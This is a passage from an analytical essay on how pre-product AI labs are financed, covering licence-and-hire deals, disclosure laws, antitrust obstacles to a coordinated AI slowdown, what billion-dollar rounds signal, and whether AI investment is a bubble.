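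The move can still weaken commitments that went beyond the law. SSI has said its first product will be safe superintelligence, but a licence with Nvidia or Google would not oblige either firm to hold back its own products until then. If a start-up had promised to let outsiders test its models, or not to use them for weapons, the hiring firm could drop the promise without announcing it. The start-up could make the licence conditional on keeping such promises, but it would then have to enforce the condition against a much larger company after losing the people best able to notice a breach.

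Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A licence that gives the hiring firm a copy of such a model would seem to meet this definition, so the start-up would have to publish the short report. But the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a hiring firm that planned to keep improving the model could rely on this exception. A licence covering only software and know-how would not count as deployment.

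New York requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements when ownership of a frontier model changes. A non-exclusive licence does not change ownership, so a licence-and-hire deal that uses one would not trigger a renewal for that reason. Regulators could close this gap by requiring any frontier developer to tell them when most of its safety or research staff leave together, and who now has copies of its models.

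### The request for an antitrust exemption

Some developers now say they may need to slow down together, and having more labs could make that harder. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Notebookcheck also lists Ilya Sutskever of SSI, so at least one head of a pre-product lab supports having the option.

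Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would prefer a joint halt. An agreement could solve this, but agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are highly suspect under US antitrust law. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

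In September Amodei called for legal permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. The government's first public response came within days, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. A moat here is a barrier that protects established companies from new ones.

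Congress had been more receptive to a limited antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But the legal risk soon became concrete when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

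Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One warned that industry groups have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request a ruse.

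Guidance may not be enough for an actual slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition was the danger. AI companies defending a slowdown would be making a similar argument. A business review letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in the September lawsuit. Lawfare published a proposal for Congress to create safe harbours for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Sharing test results would fit that model much more easily than agreeing to stop training.

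### Whether more labs make a slowdown harder

If a slowdown needed every developer to comply, the number of developers would matter a great deal. If each had a 95% chance of keeping to the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all would comply would be 77% with five developers and 49% after adding the nine labs from the funding table. New labs also have less to gain from a pause. A company with large sales can keep serving customers while it stops training, but a lab with $1 billion that spends $500 million a year would use up half its money during a one-year pause without getting closer to a product.

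Most pre-product labs have too little compute to break an agreement to slow very large training runs, so the agreement could leave them out at first. $1 billion rents roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and a lab with that many would need more than six years to do what a developer with 1 million can do in three months. Most pre-product labs also rent their chips, so a government could ask a few cloud companies to report large runs instead of negotiating with 40 labs. This would work less well for a lab that owns its chips or rents them abroad.

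Small labs would matter far more if the aim were to slow AI research. A lab of 40 people could find a method that cuts training costs tenfold, and Discovery Loop and Mirendil are trying to automate the search for such methods. Checking that a lab has stopped looking for better algorithms is much harder than counting its chips. An agreement that left out these small labs would give them time to catch up.

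An exemption would also have to specify which developers take part. If the largest developers set limits for everyone, they could lock in their lead, which is the government's concern about a moat. If they set limits only for themselves, the newest labs could continue without them. A government rule covering all developers above a compute threshold would avoid both problems without requiring the companies to agree among themselves.

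Licence-and-hire deals reduce the number of companies that would have to agree to a slowdown, without needing an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law restricts agreements between separate companies, but a company can slow its own teams. If Nvidia or Google had absorbed five labs, it could pause or speed up all five with a single decision, and nobody outside the company would have a say.

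## What the financing does and does not signal

When experienced investors put $1 billion into a lab with nothing to sell, it is tempting to conclude that the lab's idea works. Whether that follows depends on how easily a lab with a bad idea could have raised the same money. An event is a signal of something only so far as it is likelier when that thing is true than when it is false:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if true ÷ chance of the event if false)

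Suppose a lab's method has a 3% chance of reaching the frontier, or odds of 3 to 97. The lab has a 60% chance of raising $1 billion if the method works, and a 20% chance if it doesn't, because of the founders' reputation. A working method makes the round three times as likely, so news of the round increases the odds to 9 to 97, a probability of 8.5%. If money is so plentiful that a lab with a failing method raises $1 billion half the time, the same news increases the probability only to 3.6%.

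A second investment provides more information only if the investor judged the lab independently. If another firm examined the research itself and was as discerning as the first, its investment would raise the probability from 8.5% to 22%. If it invested because a famous firm already had, the probability would stay at 8.5%, regardless of the amount invested.

A small chance of a very large success can also justify the price, so a funding round does not show that investors think the lab will probably succeed.

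### Four explanations and what each predicts

Investors may back a lab without a product because they have good reason to believe that a new method can reach the frontier. They may be paying the going rate for a few rare researchers, whatever those researchers work on. They may have more money than good places to put it, and want the next Anthropic. Suppliers and large technology firms may be paying a modest sum now for a better chance to buy the lab, hire its staff or sell to it later.

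These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who leads rounds | When later rounds come | What a buyer keeps | Investors' returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed belief in a method | Investors who have examined the research | After good results | The technology | A few very large gains |
| High price for researchers | Investors who know the people | While the team stays | The people | Roughly money back, from firms that want the team |
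| Abundant capital | Funds with a lot to invest, then imitators | While the market is rising | Varies | Large on paper, little cash |
| Options for suppliers and large firms | Chip makers and cloud companies | When the supplier wants them | Whatever suits its business | Partly chip sales and cloud contracts |

### Who leads the rounds

Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's round. The company was about three months old, so the investors had little research to examine. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), from the trade site HedgeCo, describes the round as priced on pedigree and the company's commercial plans as undefined.

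The individual investors Dean names include Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded AMI Labs and World Labs respectively. Both companies are betting on world models, while Discovery Loop is betting on automated research. LeCun and Li may have invested very little, and people can reasonably back more than one approach. But their investments are better evidence that they think highly of Dean and his colleagues than that they expect automated research to succeed first.

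SSI's latest round fits informed belief better, because Nvidia saw the lab's secret research before investing. According to Dina, SSI announced the investment by saying "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling". In *英伟达向伊利亚·苏茨克维尔的AI公司SSI投资数十亿美元*, an analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu, 余 (2026) infers that Nvidia had confirmed important progress. 余 also points out that the deal gave Nvidia a testing ground for its next generation of chips.

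Nvidia would want that testing ground even if it thought SSI's research was merely promising, so the investment alone doesn't show which of the two motives it had. The price is a little more informative, if SSI's reported valuation really was unchanged after 15 months. Nvidia would probably have had to offer more if it had seen a breakthrough that other investors would also have paid for.

Nvidia's other stakes look more like options. It has invested in at least seven of the nine labs in the funding table, and some of them disagree about what is wrong with today's models. For example, Radical Ventures lists AMI Labs as betting on world models and Reflection on learning by trial and error. Investing in both makes sense for an investor that doesn't know which approach is right, especially one that sells chips to all the labs.

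### Whether later rounds follow results

Labs have often raised more money at much higher valuations. The table compares four of them. Where no final valuation is public, it uses the one under discussion.

| Lab | Earlier valuation | Later valuation | Increase | Time between | What the public had seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $5bn | $32bn | 6.4 times | 7 months | Nothing |
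| Mirendil | About $1bn | $5bn, in talks | 5 times | 5 months | One training experiment |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.5bn | $6bn | 4 times | 9 months | No product |
| Thinking Machines | $12bn | At least $40bn, in talks | 3.3 times | 14 months | Tinker, Inkling and reported sales |

Of the four labs, Thinking Machines had released the most, but its valuation rose the least. It also started from the highest valuation, which is harder to multiply, and four labs are too few to establish a pattern. The others may have shown investors private results. Still, an outsider who judged these labs' research by their valuations would have ranked SSI, which had released nothing, above Thinking Machines, which had a working product.

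The table is also evidence against the idea that investors are paying only for a few named people. Between its two valuations, Thinking Machines lost most of its co-founders and about a third of its team. If most of its value had left with them, investors should not have been discussing a valuation more than three times the earlier one. They may have valued Murati more than the rest of the team, or they may have valued the product. Investors were also paying more for almost every AI company at the time, which could have hidden the loss.

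There is plenty of evidence of such a market. According to Radical, model developers other than the frontier labs received less than $1 billion of investment a quarter until early 2024, and this financing has since been doubling every two quarters. The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic explains this timing better than any research result does.

A few firms also make many of the investment decisions. The *Venture Monitor* for the first quarter of 2026, by the data company PitchBook and the NVCA (2026), reports that five companies received $195.6 billion that quarter. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money that investors committed to US funds, and the next ten raised another 15.4%. If the same few firms invest in round after round, 20 billion-dollar rounds reflect far fewer than 20 independent judgements.

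### What buyers keep

In licence-and-hire deals, the hiring firms have mostly wanted people. Microsoft had no use for Inflection's chatbot, and Nvidia attributed only about 15% of what it paid for Groq to existing technology. These deals are a biased sample for judging whether researchers command a high price, because by definition the firm takes people and leaves the company. A fair test must also include ordinary purchases. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, whose main attraction is a platform that developers already use, and it wanted Poolside's software as well as its staff.

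Reflection AI may soon provide a better test. On October 5, 2026, it released its first model, Beam, for anyone to download. Five days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing several deals with the lab, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia might buy the company, license its technology and hire its staff, supply it with more chips, or buy more shares. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

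An option's value comes from that range of choices. Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection before the lab had a frontier model, and could decide what to do next after seeing one. Nvidia may have no contractual right to buy the lab, and other firms can bid, but an existing shareholder and chip supplier usually knows the company better than other bidders do.

The model's release also gives some evidence on whether the money produces results. Reflection released it about a year after its $2 billion round, and Thinking Machines has also released a model that anyone can download, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Both labs did what they had said they would, but neither has yet overtaken the leaders. According to Constantin, the Trump administration hopes Reflection will rival cheap Chinese open models such as DeepSeek, which is a lower target than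 matching the frontier models.

### What investors have got back

None of the nine labs has listed on a stock exchange, and no buyer is known to have acquired one, so their investors' gains exist only on paper. Licence-and-hire deals have returned from roughly the original investment, as at Inflection and Dreamer, to several times that at Windsurf, which had a popular product. Nobody has yet made the thirtyfold return on a pre-product lab that would make up for a portfolio of failures.

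This is what we would expect if investors had paid a high price for people with some resale value. It doesn't rule out that investors acted on informed belief, because most of these labs are less than two years old and Anthropic took years to become valuable.

Cash is scarce across venture investing. PitchBook's second-quarter *Venture Monitor* (PitchBook, 2026) shows that even after SpaceX listed its shares, the venture-backed companies that investors still held were worth more on paper than all the exits it counts. The ten largest remaining companies would bring in $843 billion if they listed at 40% above their latest valuations. Those valuations total about $602 billion, so the other $241 billion depends on stock market investors paying more than private investors did.

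AI companies do get bought. Fortune (2025) reported a record 317 AI exits by October 2025, making up 40% of that year's venture exit value. PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) predicts that AI start-ups will mostly be acquired rather than go public. If so, investors in labs without products depend heavily on what a few large companies will pay.

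These tests suggest that investors' main motives differ by stage. Venture firms often lead the first round, when there is little to examine except the founders, and a rising market makes them less selective. Suppliers become more important as the sums grow, and they have reasons to invest that are unrelated to the lab's chance of success. A billion-dollar first round is therefore good evidence that investors admire a team and have money to spend, but weak evidence about the team's method.

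### Who pays for frontier AI

The rounds are very large for start-ups but small for frontier AI. Radical puts the frontier labs' total funding at nearly $400 billion, ten times what neolabs have raised. Large technology firms together spend more than $400 billion a year on equipment. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports that in 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, estimates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July.

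| What | Amount | Compared with neolabs' $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Neolabs' funding over three years | $40bn | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, July 2026 | $100bn | 2.5 times |
| Frontier labs' funding to date | Nearly $400bn | 10 times |
| Worldwide venture investment, January to September 2026 | $698bn | 17 times |
| Four technology firms' capital spending, 2026 | Up to $740bn | 18 times |

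At that rate, the four firms take about 20 days to spend as much as all the neolabs have raised, and about a week to match the $15 billion that went to neolabs pursuing general intelligence. Some of the $740 billion pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, but even half that sum would be more than nine times the neolabs' total.

The figure for venture investment comes from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026), which also reports that AI companies took 82.7% of the money invested in US start-ups over those nine months. Worldwide, AI companies took 64% in the third quarter, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026), which uses Crunchbase data. Other trackers define venture investment differently. *AI megadeals drive venture capital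 to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) gives a total about 7% higher for the same quarter.

"Venture investment" is a misleading name for some of this money. Crunchbase ranks SSI's $5 billion round as one of the quarter's two largest, but Nvidia, a chip maker, reportedly supplied about $5 billion. Counting it as venture money makes venture firms look more willing to fund such labs than they are.

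Much of the money for frontier AI comes from the profits of established businesses such as advertising, online shopping, software and chips. Customers of AI products provide a growing share, and investors and lenders cover the rest. Venture firms can decide which new teams get a start, but they can't pay for many of them to compete at the frontier for long.

### How a newcomer can stay in the race

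Radical argues that the real constraint on neolabs is now guaranteed computing capacity over several years rather than capital. The two are connected, because a cloud company will not reserve chips for years without some assurance that the lab can pay. But Radical is right that cash alone isn't enough when chips are scarce, as Poolside's failed round showed.

Reflection is an example of how much a lab must spend on computing to stay competitive. The Next Web reported a $6.3 billion computing deal between Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, and another worth $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. Together they are worth more than three and a half times the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025. The lab may have raised more since, and contracts like these usually spread payments over several years. But it still has to get most of the money from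 future investors, customers or a buyer. Nvidia's offer of chips or a takeover is more attractive to a company that needs outside money than to one with its own income.

A newcomer can avoid such dependence if its method needs far less compute, as Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil hope theirs will. It can also sell a product early, as Thinking Machines did with Tinker, and use the income to bargain with suppliers. Otherwise, it can lose much of its independence between raising its first billion dollars and its fifth, because it has to accept terms from companies that may also compete with it. Those terms might include a commitment to use their chips or a say in who can buy the lab.

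### The case that this is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices that depends more on investors' hope of selling to someone else than on the companies' likely earnings. Critics of AI finance can point to spending that has run far ahead of revenue. The four firms' capital spending rose from about $410 billion in 2025 to as much as $740 billion in 2026. To break even on $740 billion over six years, they would need about $123 billion a year after running costs, more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July. The comparison is harsh because cloud companies have many other customers and use some of the chips themselves. But the firms plan to keep spending, so the amount they need to recover grows every year. Circular financing also makes it harder to tell how much demand for chips would exist without the chip makers' own money.

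OpenAI's recent figures are the critics' best new evidence. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says that its revenue is growing rapidly. In October it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.43 trillion. PitchBook calculated that this valuation was 20.4 times the $70 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI hoped to reach by the end of the year. It is 28.6 times the reported $50 billion. Reaching $70 billion would take 40% growth in the last quarter, but if the reported figures are right, revenue barely grew in October and November.

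OpenAI spent $2.84 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter. At that ratio, if costs rise 10%, revenue has to rise more than 28.4% for losses to shrink. The company had 8,000 staff in October, up from 4,500 in March. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies spending of about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, which would be an improvement, but adjusted figures usually leave out some costs.

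These losses matter to the rest of the industry because OpenAI's suppliers depend on its spending. Chips are scarce in 2026, whereas after 2000 telephone companies had laid far more cable than anyone used. But some of the demand for chips depends on investors, because customers' payments covered only about half of OpenAI's third-quarter spending. If investors stopped covering the rest, that demand would disappear even if everyone kept using ChatGPT.

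### The reply from the forecasts

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated AI. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed that about five months early. Even Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most people, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

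The scale of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is good evidence against the claim that AI companies sell only hype, because their customers can cancel. Some of the revenue depends on accounting, since Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI's reported figures have varied with the method. But even if Todd's total is a fifth too high, the two companies had $80 billion in annualised revenue by July, not far below what superforecasters expected for December.

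It is weaker evidence that today's share prices are right. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and they use their own forecasts, not the superforecasters', to decide how many data centres to build and what valuations to ask for. A company can beat the public's expectations and still disappoint investors who paid for faster growth. The forecasts also cover a period of very fast growth, and OpenAI's flat autumn came at the end of it. Two months is too short to show that growth has stopped, but a price of 28 times revenue would be hard to justify if there were many such periods.

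### Overpriced shares and mistaken technology

People who call AI a bubble sometimes mean that the shares are overpriced and sometimes that the technology won't do what its makers promise. Either can be true without the other. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001, yet online shopping worked and kept growing. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the technology but waited most of a decade to recover their money.

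PitchBook's analysts value OpenAI at about $1 trillion, 30% below the price OpenAI sought. They think the shares are too expensive, but they would not value the company so highly if they thought its technology was a mistake.

The last venture boom shows how far prices can fall on their own. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide investment reached $210.8 billion in the fourth quarter of 2021, a record that stood until the first quarter of 2026, when it reached $330.9 billion. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised money in 2021 now trade at a 59.1% discount when shareholders sell to one another, so an investor who paid $100 then would get about $41. This figure exaggerates the average loss because it excludes companies that did well enough to raise again. Many of the companies it includes still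 sell products that work.

Investors in a particular lab can lose money even as AI advances, so losses by investors in 2026 would not prove that AI has failed. Investors who buy shares in a lab at a $10 billion valuation lose 40% if it proves to be worth $6 billion, even if its method works. They can lose everything if an incumbent copies the method.

There is fairly strong evidence that pre-product labs fetch high prices, but whether their methods work is a separate and mostly open question. The technology they hope to improve on clearly works and has paying customers.

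A fall in share prices could still determine which methods get tested. Alphabet or Microsoft could cut its spending and keep its researchers, but a lab that needs a new round every two years might close before it finishes testing a good idea. Nvidia and the other large firms could then hire its team for much less than it would cost today.
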